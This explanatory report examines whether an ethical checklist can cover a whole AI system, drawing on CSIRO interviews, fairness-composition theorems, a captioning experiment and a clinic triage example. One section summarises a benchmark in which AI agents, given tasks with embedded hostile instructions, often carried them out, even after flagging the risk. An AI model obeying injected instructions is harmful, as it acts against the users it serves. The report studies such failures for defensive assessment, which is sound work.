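# Whether an ethical checklist can cover a whole AI system and its lifecycle

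## What a system-level ethical checklist is and why one was called for

An ethical checklist for artificial intelligence (AI) is a list of questions that an assessor must answer about a system that uses AI. Typical questions concern the personal data the system holds, the groups it may treat unfairly and who is responsible for its mistakes. Governments, companies and professional bodies have published such lists since about 2018. Organisations differ in whether they tailor the list to each project and whether they require evidence for every answer. AI systems usually contain far more than a trained model, and they change over years of use. Can one list cover every stage of such a system's life, every part of it, and every way the parts affect one another?

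The question comes from a study at the Commonwealth Scientific and Industrial Research Organisation (CSIRO), Australia's national science agency, where researchers interviewed 21 of the agency's scientists and engineers in early 2021. They concluded that developers checked ethical risks one at a time, mostly those involving data and models, and that a comprehensive checklist for the whole system seemed to be missing.

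### The parts of an AI system

Suppose a clinic uses a triage tool to decide which patients a doctor should see first. A trained model reads each patient's symptoms and history from a database and produces an urgency score. A nurse sees the score on a screen and uses it to order the queue. If the score passes a threshold, a rule requires the nurse to call a doctor at once.

The model is the only AI component here, meaning the only part whose behaviour comes from a trained model. The database, the screen, the nurse and the escalation rule are non-AI components, which are the other parts the system needs to do its job, whether hardware, ordinary software, people or procedures. All five, working together for one purpose, make up the AI system. *Software Engineering for Responsible AI* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2021), the first paper on the CSIRO interviews, defines an AI system in much the same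 way, as AI and non-AI components that work together towards an objective. Counting the nurse as a component makes explicit a human role that an engineer's diagram can easily leave out. This wider view is now common in risk work too. For example, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, treats the system with its tools, interfaces and surrounding software as the thing to assess, rather than the model alone.

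An interaction occurs when one component influences another through data, commands, feedback or habit. For example, after some months of sensible scores, the nurse may stop opening the records of patients whom the model rates as low-risk. If the clinic then retrains the model on the nurse's decisions, the model learns partly from its own earlier scores. Testing the model on old cases or watching the nurse for a morning would not reveal this. Emergent behaviour is behaviour of the whole system that arises from such interactions and does not show when each component is examined alone.

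Anyone who assesses the tool must also set the system boundary, which separates what the assessment examines from what it treats as surroundings. The ambulance service that takes the clinic's worst cases could fall on either side. The lifecycle runs from planning through design, building, testing, deployment and operation to retirement. In safety engineering, a loss is an outcome that a stakeholder finds unacceptable, such as a patient collapsing in the waiting room. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to a loss, such as an urgent case sitting low in a queue that nobody is watching.

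### The CSIRO interviews

Three papers report the interviews from this one study. Lu and colleagues' paper came first. *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues, 2021) then organised the material by principle, and *Towards Operationalising Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Lu and colleagues, 2022) organised it by the steps of software development. All three have the same participants and counts, so agreement between them doesn't strengthen the findings.

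The researchers invited people across the agency to take part, asked interviewees to suggest colleagues, and stopped when further interviews no longer seemed to bring new views. Twelve of the 21 people interviewed led teams or groups, and most of the others were research scientists. Ten worked mainly in computer science, six in health and biosecurity, and five in land and water. Three interviewers, with backgrounds in machine learning, software engineering and ethics, took part in each interview. The interviews lasted from 22 to 59 minutes.

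Each interviewee first received a summary of the eight voluntary principles in the Australian Government's *Australia's AI Ethics Principles* (2019). The interviewers then asked which three or four principles mattered most in that person's work, how each had come up, what the team had done about it, and which tools or processes would have helped. Afterwards, the researchers used the eight principles as preset themes and counted the interviews in which each occurred.

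| Principle | What it requires | Interviews (of 21) |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability and safety | The system works reliably for its intended purpose | 19 (90%) |
| Transparency and explainability | People know when AI significantly affects them, and can find out what it does and why | 18 (86%) |
| Privacy protection and security | The system respects privacy and keeps data secure | 17 (81%) |
| Accountability | Identifiable people answer for each phase of the lifecycle, and humans can oversee the system | 13 (62%) |
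| Human, social and environmental wellbeing | The system benefits individuals, society and the environment | 11 (52%) |
| Fairness | The system is inclusive and accessible and does not discriminate unfairly | 10 (48%) |
| Contestability | People whom the system significantly affects can challenge its use or results in good time | 8 (38%) |
| Human-centred values | The system respects human rights, diversity and autonomy | 3 (14%) |

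These figures add up to 99, or fewer than five principles per interview, which is roughly what one would expect when interviewers ask for three or four and let the conversation range beyond that. A low count therefore shows only that a principle was not foremost in developers' minds, not that they neglected it.

Still, the order may be meaningful, because developers can do a good deal about the top three by working on data and models. For contestability, a patient who wants to dispute a place in the queue needs a person to complain to and a procedure for changing the result, which retraining the model doesn't provide. One interviewee, however, took contestability to mean that people can interpret the system's decisions, which does depend on the model. Human-centred values came up mostly in projects created with Indigenous groups, and one participant thought they were less applicable where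 nobody deals with the AI directly.

The Australian Government's *Guidance for AI Adoption*, published in October 2025, builds on the eight principles and contains six practices for organisations that use AI. The older principles remain useful for sorting checklist questions by ethical concern, because each covers one kind of concern and they resemble the principles that other governments have issued.

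### How the developers assessed risk

Some teams did assess ethical risk formally. One interviewee described a lengthy privacy impact assessment, after which the team added platform controls that let people mark what they did not want others to see. Lu and colleagues object only that the assessment was done at one step of development and never repeated, a pattern they call "done-once-and-forget". This is a weakness for a system that keeps learning from new data. If the clinic assesses its triage model in March and retrains it in September, the March answers describe a model that is no longer in use.

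Some interviewees at CSIRO did not want more assessment. One said that explanations matter only until people know how risky a system is, and that they are no longer needed once it works most of the time. Another wanted systems designed to fail safely, but admitted that developers can foresee only some kinds of failure. Some also thought developers' responsibility was limited in time, and one participant doubted that developers should care whether a system still works in ten years, since by then they no longer control it.

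The second complaint is that developers considered ethical issues in isolation, which is a serious problem because the principles conflict. Aggregating records protects privacy but deprives the model of detail about how the data are distributed. Restricting medical data to one ethnic group can make it easier to build a model that works, but it disadvantages everyone outside that group. According to all the papers except the principle-by-principle one, developers usually handled such conflicts by following one principle and overriding the other, without leaving the choice to the stakeholders. An assessor who considers privacy alone will record a success without noticing what the team gave up to achieve it.

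Some principles contained nothing that could be checked. A project might aim for environmental benefit, for instance through better yield forecasts for a species of grass, but leave it out of the requirements that anyone would verify. Much of the remaining work was manual. One team looked through its video data to make sure no one appeared in it.

Developers checked issues separately and mostly around data and models, so Sanderson and colleagues concluded in the 2022 paper that there "appears to be" no system-level checklist that covers all ethical aspects through the full lifecycle. That conclusion prompted the question this report examines. They were right to be cautious, because they inferred the gap from what 21 people described doing and had not searched the published lists for a counterexample.

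### The case for looking at the whole system

They want such a checklist because an AI model does nothing useful until someone connects it to other components, and the combination may behave in ways that neither the model nor those components do alone. Ethical assessment must therefore cover the AI components, the non-AI components and the connections between them. This can easily go wrong in the development process they describe. After the requirements are set, one branch designs, builds and tests ordinary software, while the other prepares data and trains and evaluates the model. The branches meet only at deployment, so there may be no whole system to examine until most of the checking is over.

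The papers offer this as an argument from engineering. The interviews did not test it, and the evidence that a system can fail even when each of its parts passes comes from other work. But several interviewees gave examples that fit the argument. One worried about a drone whose remote pilot flicks the switch to disable the autonomous system and gets no response. The papers mention a failed radio link as a possible cause, which testing the model's accuracy would not reveal. Another interviewee had built a system to make recommendations by criteria agreed with the client, who then decided by different criteria. Connections between parts can also protect people. In one clinical project, clinicians could still put forward for review a patient whom the system had not flagged as high-risk. An assessor who looked only at the model would have missed this safeguard, which consisted of a person and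 a procedure.

The choice of interviewees may limit how far the findings generalise. All 21 worked for one research agency, had volunteered or been recommended, and knew that the subject was ethics. A bigger problem is that most were researchers who concentrated on model development. People who build models will talk about data and models when asked about ethics, so the narrow focus that the papers report may partly reflect who was interviewed. A product manager or a hospital's IT department might have described other checks. Lu and colleagues thought the study generalisable to most AI development teams, but by 2022 the claim was only that it might be relevant to many.

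Later evidence suggests that the narrow focus was not just local. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of industry practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025. It found that practice had become more formal, especially from 2023 on, with dedicated staff, established testing procedures and checklists that teams adapt to their own work. The CSIRO findings are out of date in that respect. But the tools and processes still dealt disproportionately with model outputs and left other stages, such as data labelling and initial problem framing, without support. The literature also consists mostly of interviews, so it describes what practitioners report more than what researchers have observed, and its participants are mainly American and European.

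### Four things a checklist can cover

Calling a checklist comprehensive means little without saying what it should cover, and there are at least four possibilities: lifecycle stages, components, interactions and ethical concerns. For each of these, we define coverage as the share of a stated set of items that at least one question on the checklist addresses. We devised this four-part measure for this report, and it does not come from the CSIRO papers or a published standard.

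A checklist for the triage tool could be called comprehensive because it covers every lifecycle stage or every ethical concern, yet still miss most of the tool's components and interactions. The tool has seven stages, five components and, under the Australian principles, eight concerns. It also has six main interactions: the database feeds the model, the model's score goes to the screen and to the escalation rule, the screen and the rule each direct the nurse, and the nurse writes decisions back into the database. A list of eight questions about the model's test results, one for each principle, would cover all eight concerns but only one stage, one component and none of the interactions. A list that repeats one question about the database's security at every stage would cover all seven stages but only one concern and one component.

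Full marks on all four scores would still be a modest achievement, because they require only one question per item and people can answer a question carelessly. The scores also don't show which combinations of stage, component and concern the checklist covers. Seven stages, five components and eight concerns make 280 combinations, not counting interactions. No clinic will answer 280 questions about its waiting room, so whoever writes the checklist has to choose which combinations to include.

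Real lists are lopsided in the same way. *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2023), from the same CSIRO group, compared 16 frameworks for assessing AI risk. It classed a recommended practice from the engineering body IEEE as covering every stage but only two of the eight principles, and Microsoft's impact assessment template as covering all eight principles but specifying no stages. The paper's six stages run from planning to operation and monitoring, so "every stage" does not include retirement.

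The CSIRO interviews produced another example. In the principle-by-principle paper, Sanderson and colleagues warn against treating responsible AI as a matter of completing activity checklists, but also propose one of their own for making results reproducible. Its eight items all concern data or models, including how the team pre-processed the data, which algorithms it chose and how it set the model's parameters. That scope is sensible for reproducing a result, but it leaves out the nurse and the escalation rule.

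One framework complicates the claim that nothing comprehensive existed. The European Commission's expert group on AI issued the final version of its Assessment List for Trustworthy AI in July 2020, seven months before the first CSIRO interview. Xia and colleagues class it as covering all eight principles and all six of their stages, so by those two measures a comprehensive list was already available, whether or not the interviewees used it. The other two measures are whether a list covers components and the interactions between them. Xia and colleagues found that many frameworks ignore how their questions depend on one another, but their comparison has no category for links between components. One would have to read the questions to know whether the European list, or the Responsible AI Question Bank that Xia and colleagues later built, covers components and interactions.

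## Why checking the data and the model is not enough

Questions about interactions take time to write and answer, so they are worth including only if they reveal failures that questions about the data and the model miss. Computer scientists have proved that fair decisions can combine into unfair ones. An experiment on image captions showed that correcting one part of a system can make the captions worse. Tests of AI agents found that the same model was several times less safe in one piece of software than in another.

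### Fair steps can make an unfair process

Suppose the clinic changes its rule so that a patient sees a doctor early only if the model flags the case and the nurse agrees. An assessor tests the two steps separately on 100 patients from group A and 100 from group B, all equally in need of early care. The model flags 50 patients in each group. The nurse reads the same 200 files without the model's scores and approves 50 in each group, so both steps pass a test of equal treatment.

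The two groups' files differ, though. Group A's files are full, and the nurse and the model rely on different parts of them, so a flag from the model doesn't change how likely the nurse is to approve a patient. Group B's files contain little except a referral letter. The nurse and the model both rely on that letter and choose the same 50 patients. When the clinic combines the steps, the nurse approves 25 of the 50 flagged patients in group A and all 50 in group B.

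| | Model flags | Nurse approves | Both | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50% | 50% | 25% | 75% |
| Group B | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Group B gets early care twice as often as group A. If the clinic instead saw anyone whom either the model or the nurse picked, group A would get early care more often, at 75% to group B's 50%. The assessor can't even tell from the separate pass rates which group will get early care less often.

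The clinic's figures are invented, but the condition behind them comes from *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018), which asks whether a system built from fair classifiers is itself fair. (A classifier here is any procedure that gives each person a yes or a no, possibly with an element of chance.) Write p for a person's chance of passing the first step and q for their chance of passing the second. If each step has the same average pass rate in both groups, the combined process treats the groups equally only when the average of p × q is also the same in both. In group B, half the patients have p = q = 1 and the rest have p = q = 0, so the average product is 0.5. In group A, all four combinations of 0 and 1 are equally common, so the average product is 0.25. Testing the steps one at a time measures the averages of p and q, which do not determine the average of p × q.

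Most of the paper uses a stricter standard, called individual fairness, which requires similar people to have similar chances. Someone must first determine how far apart any two people are for a given decision, and their chances of a yes can then differ by no more than that distance. Dwork and Ilvento prove that when two tasks compete for the same person, classifiers that are individually fair alone can be unfair together. Such classifiers exist for any two tasks with non-trivial measures of distance and any rule for choosing between the tasks.

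Their main example is a web page with room for one advertisement. Suppose a grocery service and an employer bid for visitors, and the grocery service wins whenever both bid. Two visitors are equally qualified for the job, so the employer bids for each with probability 0.8. The grocery service bids with probability 0.75 for one visitor, a new parent, and 0.25 for the other, a difference that their shopping needs justify. The job advertisement therefore reaches the parent with probability (1 − 0.75) × 0.8 = 0.2 and the other visitor with probability (1 − 0.25) × 0.8 = 0.6, even though neither advertiser has treated anyone unfairly by its own measure.

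The employer may be unable to fix this from its own data. If it notices that few women see the advertisement, it can bid more to reach women in general, but the extra bids will mostly reach women the grocery service isn't trying to reach. Men and women may then see the advertisement at equal rates while mothers still rarely see it. The employer is unlikely to have records of who is a parent, and in some places the law forbids collecting that information.

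A university can produce the same effect without any competition between its offices. Suppose it admits ten equally qualified students. Two have their own funding, five need a quarter of their tuition covered, and three need all of it covered. The financial aid office has little money, so it gives every student the same chance of a full aid package. Admissions and financial aid have each treated all ten alike, but the two funded students can attend without a package, while the other eight can attend only if they happen to get one.

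These theorems show that bad combinations exist, but not how often they arise. Dwork and Ilvento think they are common in practice, and cite field studies in which job advertisements reached men and women unevenly. They also find cases where fairness survives. When students apply to several equally good colleges and need only one acceptance, the result depends on their chances. A student with a 50% chance at each of two colleges has a 75% chance of at least one place, while a student with a 1% chance at each has about a 2% chance, so the gap between them grows from 49 to 73 percentage points. But if every student already has at least an even chance of a place, adding another fair college that gives everyone at least an even chance keeps the whole system fair.

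Separate checks can even be enough, under conditions that Bower, Strauss and colleagues (2017) worked out for hiring in *Fair Pipelines*. They consider a company that chooses whom to interview and then whom to hire, and they compare the chances of qualified people in each group. Suppose 90 applicants come from a majority and 10 from a minority, with equal shares qualified, and the company has 20 interviews and two jobs. A neutral process would hire 0.2 minority applicants on average. If the company gives qualified minority applicants three times the majority's chance at one step, whichever it is, the average rises to 0.5. The factors multiply, so tripling the chance at one step and cutting it to a third at the other restores the average to 0.2.

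This works only if "qualified" means the same thing in both steps. Interviewers usually choose by CV, and an applicant who can do the job may have a poor CV because nobody ever explained how to write one. Choosing fairly among people with good CVs is then different from choosing fairly among people who can do the job, and Bower and colleagues show that the guarantee can fail. An assessor who wants to rely on separate checks must therefore first establish how the steps interact.

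When the guarantee fails, the damage has no fixed limit. Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020), in *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, study processes in which people drop out along the way and later decisions depend on who remains, as when a company hires a team and later promotes its best performer. Unfairness builds up gradually in other kinds of repeated decision, but here it can be arbitrarily large after only two steps. They also show that naive auditing misses systematic unfairness of this kind, and that whoever designs one stage must take some account of the other, though the designers of the early stage need not fix every later decision in advance.

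### Unfair parts can make a fair whole

A whole system can also pass a check that one of its components fails, so a failed component check is not necessarily grounds for rejection. Dwork and Ilvento give the example of a school where the soccer team and the orchestra practise at the same time. Soccer trials come first, and a student who makes the team can't join the orchestra.

Suppose two students play the violin equally well, and the orchestra wants to give each a 60% chance of joining. One is also a good soccer player, with a 50% chance of making the soccer team and playing soccer instead. If the orchestra treats everyone who auditions alike, the soccer player has only a 30% chance of joining, while the other student has 60%. To correct this, the orchestra can halve the chances of students who were never likely to play soccer, so that both violinists have a 30% chance overall.

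An auditor who looked only at the auditions would see the orchestra accept 60% of soccer players and 30% of equally good musicians who don't play soccer, and would report a bias, even though the school as a whole treats the two students equally. Fewer students get in under this correction, unless the orchestra raises everyone's chances to make up for it. The correction also depends on how the soccer coach chooses players. If that changes, the orchestra's figures will be wrong, even if its own procedure hasn't changed.

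For the web page with one advertisement, Dwork and Ilvento propose another remedy that needs no such knowledge. The page chooses an advertiser at random before anyone bids, with the same odds for every visitor, and only that advertiser decides whether to show its advertisement. Each advertiser's fair classifier then stays fair, because the others can't take away its visitors. The drawback is that the page may stay empty when the chosen advertiser declines. The system's fairness comes from a simple rule outside the classifiers, which an assessor could easily leave off a list of AI components.

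### Better parts can make a worse system

Researchers can define fairness exactly and prove theorems about it, but for most other qualities the evidence has to come from experiments. An early one, in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2017), examined a system that wrote captions for photographs. Such captions can describe images to people with impaired vision.

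The system had three trained components that ran in sequence. A visual detector chose words from a vocabulary of 1,000 for what it found in the image. A language model, which had no access to the image, turned those words into up to 500 likely captions. A reranker then compared the captions with the image and chose the best. Paid online workers rated the captions for 1,000 images and found 57.8% of the captions satisfactory.

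Nushi and colleagues tested which component was worth improving by having workers correct one component's output by hand, feeding the corrected output back into the system, and asking workers to rate the new captions. Workers corrected the detector's output by adding and removing words. For the language model, they marked captions that made no sense or read badly, and the researchers removed these. For the reranker, workers chose the best of its top ten captions.

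| Component corrected | Satisfactory captions | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | – |
| Visual detector | 68.0% | 18% |
| Language model | 59.3% | 3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% | 27% |
| All three | 86.9% | 50% |

Correcting the reranker helped more than correcting the detector, which the designers had expected to matter most. On average, improving the parts improved the system, and the gains roughly added up. The three separate improvements total 27.5 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when workers corrected everything.

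The averages hide cases where a correction made the caption worse. For one photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly included "computer" in its list. After workers corrected the list, the language model rated a teddy bear with glasses as improbable and produced a caption about a person instead, a larger mistake that the original one had prevented. Correcting only the detector's words for activities lowered the share of satisfactory captions slightly, from 57.8% to 57.1%. The drop could be chance, but it is plausible that the corrections caused it, because the language model sometimes produced nonsense, such as a woman "holding an office", when given the right activity.

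Captioning technology has changed a lot since then, so the percentages are only of historical interest. The experiment was also arguably unfair to the system, because nobody retrained the language model to work with the better word lists. But *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) showed that improving one model can make a system worse even after developers retrain the models that depend on it. The researchers observed this in a realistic system for detecting cars and pedestrians, and attributed it to entanglement between the models.

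Retraining is even harder when the next component is a person. Suppose the clinic's model has always overrated chest pain in young patients, and the nurse has learned to discount those scores. The supplier corrects the fault, and the new version does better on every test, so anyone answering a checklist question about the model's accuracy would report an improvement. But a nurse who isn't told about the change will keep discounting scores that are now right, and a young patient with a real heart problem may wait longer than before.

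### The same model in different surroundings

A component can also become less safe without changing, because someone has connected it to different things. Language models are a clear example, since many organisations use the same few models inside different software. An AI agent consists of a language model and a harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and permissions and carries out its actions. The benchmark *HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, August 2026) tested how far the harness affects safety.

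The benchmark has 128 cases. In each, an agent must do a legitimate task while some of the material it works with contains a hostile instruction. The researchers recorded whether the agent finished the task and whether the hostile instruction succeeded. They tested four models in each of three harnesses, called OpenClaw, Hermes and Nanobot, and two more models in OpenClaw only, for 14 configurations in total. They ran each configuration on every case three times, in a sealed environment with no real accounts or money. The table gives the share of runs in which the hostile instruction succeeded, for the four models tested in all three harnesses.

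| Model | OpenClaw | Hermes | Nanobot |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2% | 14.8% | 26.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 23.8% | 12.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 65.4% | 37.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9% | 65.6% | 55.2% |

GLM-5.2 was more than four times as vulnerable in OpenClaw as in Nanobot. It was the safest of the four models in Nanobot, but MiniMax M3 was safer in the other two harnesses. No harness was safest for every model. MiniMax M3 was safer in Hermes than in Nanobot, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro was safer in OpenClaw than in Hermes. A buyer who tests models in only one harness could therefore choose poorly for another.

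GLM-5.2 still completed 92.9% of the legitimate tasks in Nanobot, compared with 95.3% in OpenClaw and 96.8% in Hermes, so refusing to work does not explain its safety in Nanobot. Across all models, agents in OpenClaw both finished the task and followed the hostile instruction in 59% of runs. A check of task completion alone would have counted those runs as successes.

Another language model, GPT-5.4, judged the runs. Bai and colleagues checked 360 of its verdicts on hostile instructions against fixed rules, and the two agreed in 89.7% of cases. Errors of that size make the small difference between DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 in Hermes meaningless, but they are unlikely to explain a gap of 42 percentage points for GLM-5.2. Individual runs suggest that this gap may arise because the harnesses differ in how they present the source of an instruction and whether the user authorised it. But the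 researchers compared whole harnesses rather than changing one feature at a time, so they can't say which feature made the difference.

A checklist that begins with ordinary operation would also miss the riskiest stage in these tests. In all three harnesses, hostile instructions succeeded most often, on average, while the agent was setting up the harness itself, including its connections and security settings.

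### The argument that safety belongs to the whole system

Safety engineers reached a general version of this conclusion by studying accidents, long before language models existed. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, July 2026) applies it to AI. (AUC, the area under the curve, is a common score for how well a model tells two classes apart.) The argument has four premises.

1. Safety concerns losses, such as injury or wrongful refusal of care, and losses happen to people when a system is in use.
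2. A component check shows whether a part meets its specification under the conditions that the testers assumed.
3. What a system does in use depends on its structure too, including how information and control pass between its parts, some of which are people.
4. Scores for accuracy, fairness or robustness describe the model, so they are component checks, however large the model is.

If all four are true, a loss can still occur when every part of a system meets its specification. Good model scores are then necessary for safety but not sufficient. Kroll and colleagues call safety an emergent property, meaning only that it is simple to describe in terms of the whole system and needlessly complicated to describe in terms of separate parts. An engineer can still trace an accident back to particular parts and the connections between them.

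The premise about specifications is the most open to dispute. A critic could say that if the system failed, someone must have written a bad specification, and that checking the components against a better one would have been enough. This is true in principle. A specification for the clinic's model could include "the nurse must not stop reading the files of patients with low scores". But nobody could write that requirement without first studying the nurse, and nobody could test it on the model alone. Writing and testing the better specification would still require system-level work.

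The accidents are weaker evidence than they seem. Kroll and colleagues present Chernobyl as a disaster in which investigators found no specific component failure, but they also say in the same paper that the Soviet nuclear industry ignored design flaws. Whether a badly designed part that works as designed counts as "passing" depends partly on the definition. They also draw their lessons from famous disasters, which can show that a kind of failure is possible but not how often systems with sound parts fail.

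Two of their cases are especially useful for someone writing a checklist. In the first, US healthcare providers used a model to decide which high-risk patients should get extra care. Its developers used the cost of each patient's past care as a measure of how ill the patient was. Because of inequalities in American society, far less money is spent on Black patients than on white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model systematically underestimated Black patients' needs. The developers missed this even though they had been explicitly concerned about bias.

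An assessor asking the usual questions could have found nothing wrong, because the cost records could have been complete and correct and the model could have predicted costs accurately for both groups. The fault was a mismatch between the model, which estimated cost, and the care programme, which needed a measure of illness. One could reasonably call this a data problem, because the developers chose the wrong quantity to predict. But an assessor would find it only by asking how the programme will use the score, which tests of predictive accuracy don't cover.

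The second case does not involve machine learning. Boeing added a new subsystem to its 737 MAX 8 airliner and told regulators that the subsystem's good record in a military aircraft, the KC-46 tanker, was sufficient evidence of safety. The airliner's version differed in important ways, and nobody told the pilots. A series of fatal accidents followed, and the whole fleet was grounded for well over a year. As with GLM-5.2, a result from one setting did not carry over to another.

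Kroll and colleagues blame business pressure, which led Boeing to suppress many safety activities around the new subsystem, so the case doesn't show that good parts alone caused the disaster. The narrower lesson for a checklist is that an answer such as "this component has a good safety record" means little unless the assessor also asks where the component got that record and what has changed since.

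### Whether better models would solve this

Some readers will think that these problems reflect immature technology, that models make fewer mistakes every year, and that a good enough model will cope with a poor harness, a confusing database or a tired nurse.

The evidence partly supports that view. HarnessRisk found that the choice of model affected safety more than the choice of harness. Within any one harness, the safest and least safe of the four models in the table differed by 43 to 51 percentage points, while moving one model between harnesses changed its result by 16 to 42 points. Models that recognised risks more often also tended to be safer. In the captioning experiment, correcting all three components raised the share of satisfactory captions by half. Replacing a weak model with a strong one, where possible, is usually worthwhile.

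Some of the failures above would remain, however, because they don't come from mistakes by the model. Dwork and Ilvento's theorems assume that every classifier is already perfectly fair by its own measure, so no individual classifier can be made fairer by that measure. A better version of the healthcare model would have predicted costs more accurately and so reproduced the inequality in spending more faithfully. Better musical judgement would not help the orchestra estimate how likely each student is to make the soccer team. Cases like these call for information about another part of the system, or a decision about what the system is for.

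An agent can also notice a danger without preventing it. In OpenClaw, GLM-5.2 explicitly identified a security risk in 92.2% of its runs, yet hostile instructions succeeded in 54.7%, so in at least 46.9% of runs it identified a risk and the instructions still succeeded. In Hermes it identified a risk in only 61.9% of runs but was much safer. MiniMax M3 in OpenClaw pointed out a risk in 97.9% of runs, and hostile instructions still succeeded in 31.2%. Bai and colleagues conclude that detection must come with controls that block unsafe actions. Such controls belong to the harness or to the people in charge of it.

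A more ambitious reply is that one very capable model could replace several components, leaving fewer connections to go wrong. Kroll and colleagues answer that a large model treated as a single component merely hides many inputs, functions and human choices. That answer seems a little too quick, because replacing three captioning components with one model would remove the word list that caused the trouble with the teddy bear. But the new model would still need data, permission to act and someone to use its output, and those connections would still need checking. A capable model could help with the checking if it had access to the whole system, though that would still be system-level assessment, which using a single model was supposed to make unnecessary.

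Adding a person as a safeguard has similar limits. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car failed to recognise a cyclist and killed her. A safety driver was in the car to take over, but Kroll and colleagues note that people who only supervise automation become complacent and lose track of the situation. Prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. This arrangement would have passed a checklist that only requires that a human can intervene. It would be better to check whether the person has the information, time and attention to do so.

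### What component checks are still for

Data and models still need to be checked. Kroll and colleagues don't dismiss technical work on AI performance and reliability, and they call component testing "necessary but insufficient" for assessing a system. Some faults lie entirely within one component. Their example is the FDIV bug, a division error in certain Intel processors that complete testing of the chip would have revealed. Similarly, if the clinic's model can't read children's records, it is much easier to discover this from test data than when children are waiting to be seen.

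System-level remedies also depend on sound parts. Choosing an advertiser at random makes the web page fair only if each advertiser's own classifier is fair. In hiring, a later step often can't repair an earlier one. Bower and colleagues point out that if a company interviews only one or two people from a minority, hiring them all may still leave the result unfair. Similarly, for 19.2% of the captioning system's images, most workers found no good caption among the reranker's top ten, so choosing better among those ten could not have helped.

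When a system fails, component checks help locate the cause. Nushi and colleagues could identify where to invest only because they corrected each component in turn and then measured the final captions. The full procedure cost $1,850 for 1,000 images, and its results contradicted what the designers believed about their own system. The important step was judging each correction by its effect on the output users saw. A team that measured only the detector's word lists would have seen them improve without learning anything about the teddy bear.

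The result of a component check therefore applies only to that part under the conditions of the check, and an assessor should record those conditions. For example, "The model resisted hostile instructions in 87% of runs" is incomplete without the name of the harness. If a part fails, the assessor should investigate before rejecting it, because it may be correcting for something else, as the orchestra's apparently biased auditions may be. Whether the part passes or fails, the checklist also needs a question about the whole system. If the checklist includes a question about whether the model flags equal shares of equally ill patients in each group, it should also include one about what share of each group sees a doctor early. The clinic can answer the second question by counting. It is harder to know which questions about the whole system to ask before anything has gone wrong. Hazard-finding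 methods such as System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) are meant to help with this, but some failures will come to light only in trials of the assembled system.

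## Drawing the system boundary and listing the parts

An assessor has to decide what the system includes before assessing all of it. For example, if a clinic uses an AI system and nobody lists the receptionist who types in each patient's symptoms, the checklist will cover the receptionist only by luck.

No system boundary is correct in itself. The Eclipse Foundation, which hosts open-source software projects, calls the boundary an "arbitrary construct" in a glossary for safety analysis and says it may mark only a division of responsibility. Two careful assessors could therefore draw the boundary in different places, and a third person can judge between them only if both wrote down their reasons.

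### The task in five steps

1. State the system's purpose in one sentence.
2. List the components: models, data stores, sensors, ordinary software, interfaces, people, procedures and suppliers.
3. Draw an arrow for every connection and label it with what passes along it, such as data, a command or a complaint.
4. Name who controls each component, meaning who can change it or stop it.
5. Record what stays outside the boundary, why, and what the assessment assumes about it.

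The purpose comes first because it determines what counts as a part. If the triage tool exists to rank patients by urgency, the nurse can be the last component. If it exists to get urgent patients to a doctor in time, the doctor is a component too, since even a perfect ranking doesn't achieve that when no doctor is free. The clinic's list grows from five components to twelve when it adopts the second purpose and someone asks what feeds the database and who maintains the model.

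| Component | Kind | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Triage model | Model | Supplier |
| Patient database | Data store | IT manager |
| Blood-pressure monitor | Sensor | Nurse |
| Security software | Ordinary software | Outside security firm |
| Nurse's screen | Interface | IT manager |
| Receptionist | Person | Practice manager |
| Nurse | Person | Medical director |
| Doctor | Person | Medical director |
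| Escalation rule | Procedure | Medical director |
| Retraining procedure | Procedure | Clinic and supplier |
| Complaints procedure | Procedure | Practice manager |
| Model supplier | Supplier | Nobody at the clinic, beyond the contract |

Outsiders wholly or partly control four of the twelve parts. The retraining procedure has two controllers, so the assessor should also find out which of them can refuse a new version of the model.

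The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) draws control as a hierarchy in which commands point down and feedback points up. Sometimes the drawing alone exposes a flaw, such as a person who gives commands without the information needed to choose them well. At the clinic, the medical director sets the score at which the nurse must call a doctor, but no arrow shows the director getting feedback on how often the rule is triggered or how many of the patients who triggered it needed help. An arrow shows only that a channel exists, and the nurse may still ignore the rule or the doctor may not answer the phone.

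The handbook recommends starting with broad groups, such as listing two or three pilots as one flight crew. The clinic can likewise treat all its nurses as one component as long as they do the same job with the same information. A night nurse who works with no doctor in the building needs a separate entry.

Recording what stays outside the system is the step people are most likely to skip. The clinic might record that the ambulance service is outside because the clinic can't control when ambulances arrive, and that the assessment assumes an ambulance may take an hour. It might also place patients outside because nobody at the clinic directs them, and assume that some will exaggerate their symptoms and others will play them down. A later assessor can then check whether these assumptions still hold.

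### Narrow and broad definitions

Published definitions of an AI system differ widely in how much they include. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines it narrowly, as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. Under this definition, the nurse is part of the environment that the score influences. A nurse who stops opening the files of low-scoring patients therefore changes the environment without changing the system.

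A commentary in Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries* objects that the words "machine-based" may be too limiting when a person has to complete the system's work, and that they leave out the people who label its data. It suggests that "engineered system", a phrase from the international standard ISO/IEC 22989, might cover both people and machines.

Kroll and colleagues define the system much more broadly. Their definition includes data pipelines, interfaces and logs, as well as how an organisation chose the problem, how it approves and buys products, its staff's incentives and beliefs, and the political and economic forces around them. Suppose the practice manager earns a bonus for short average waits. An assessor using the OECD's definition has no place to record this, but one using the broader definition can ask whether the bonus pushes the nurse to see quick cases before urgent ones.

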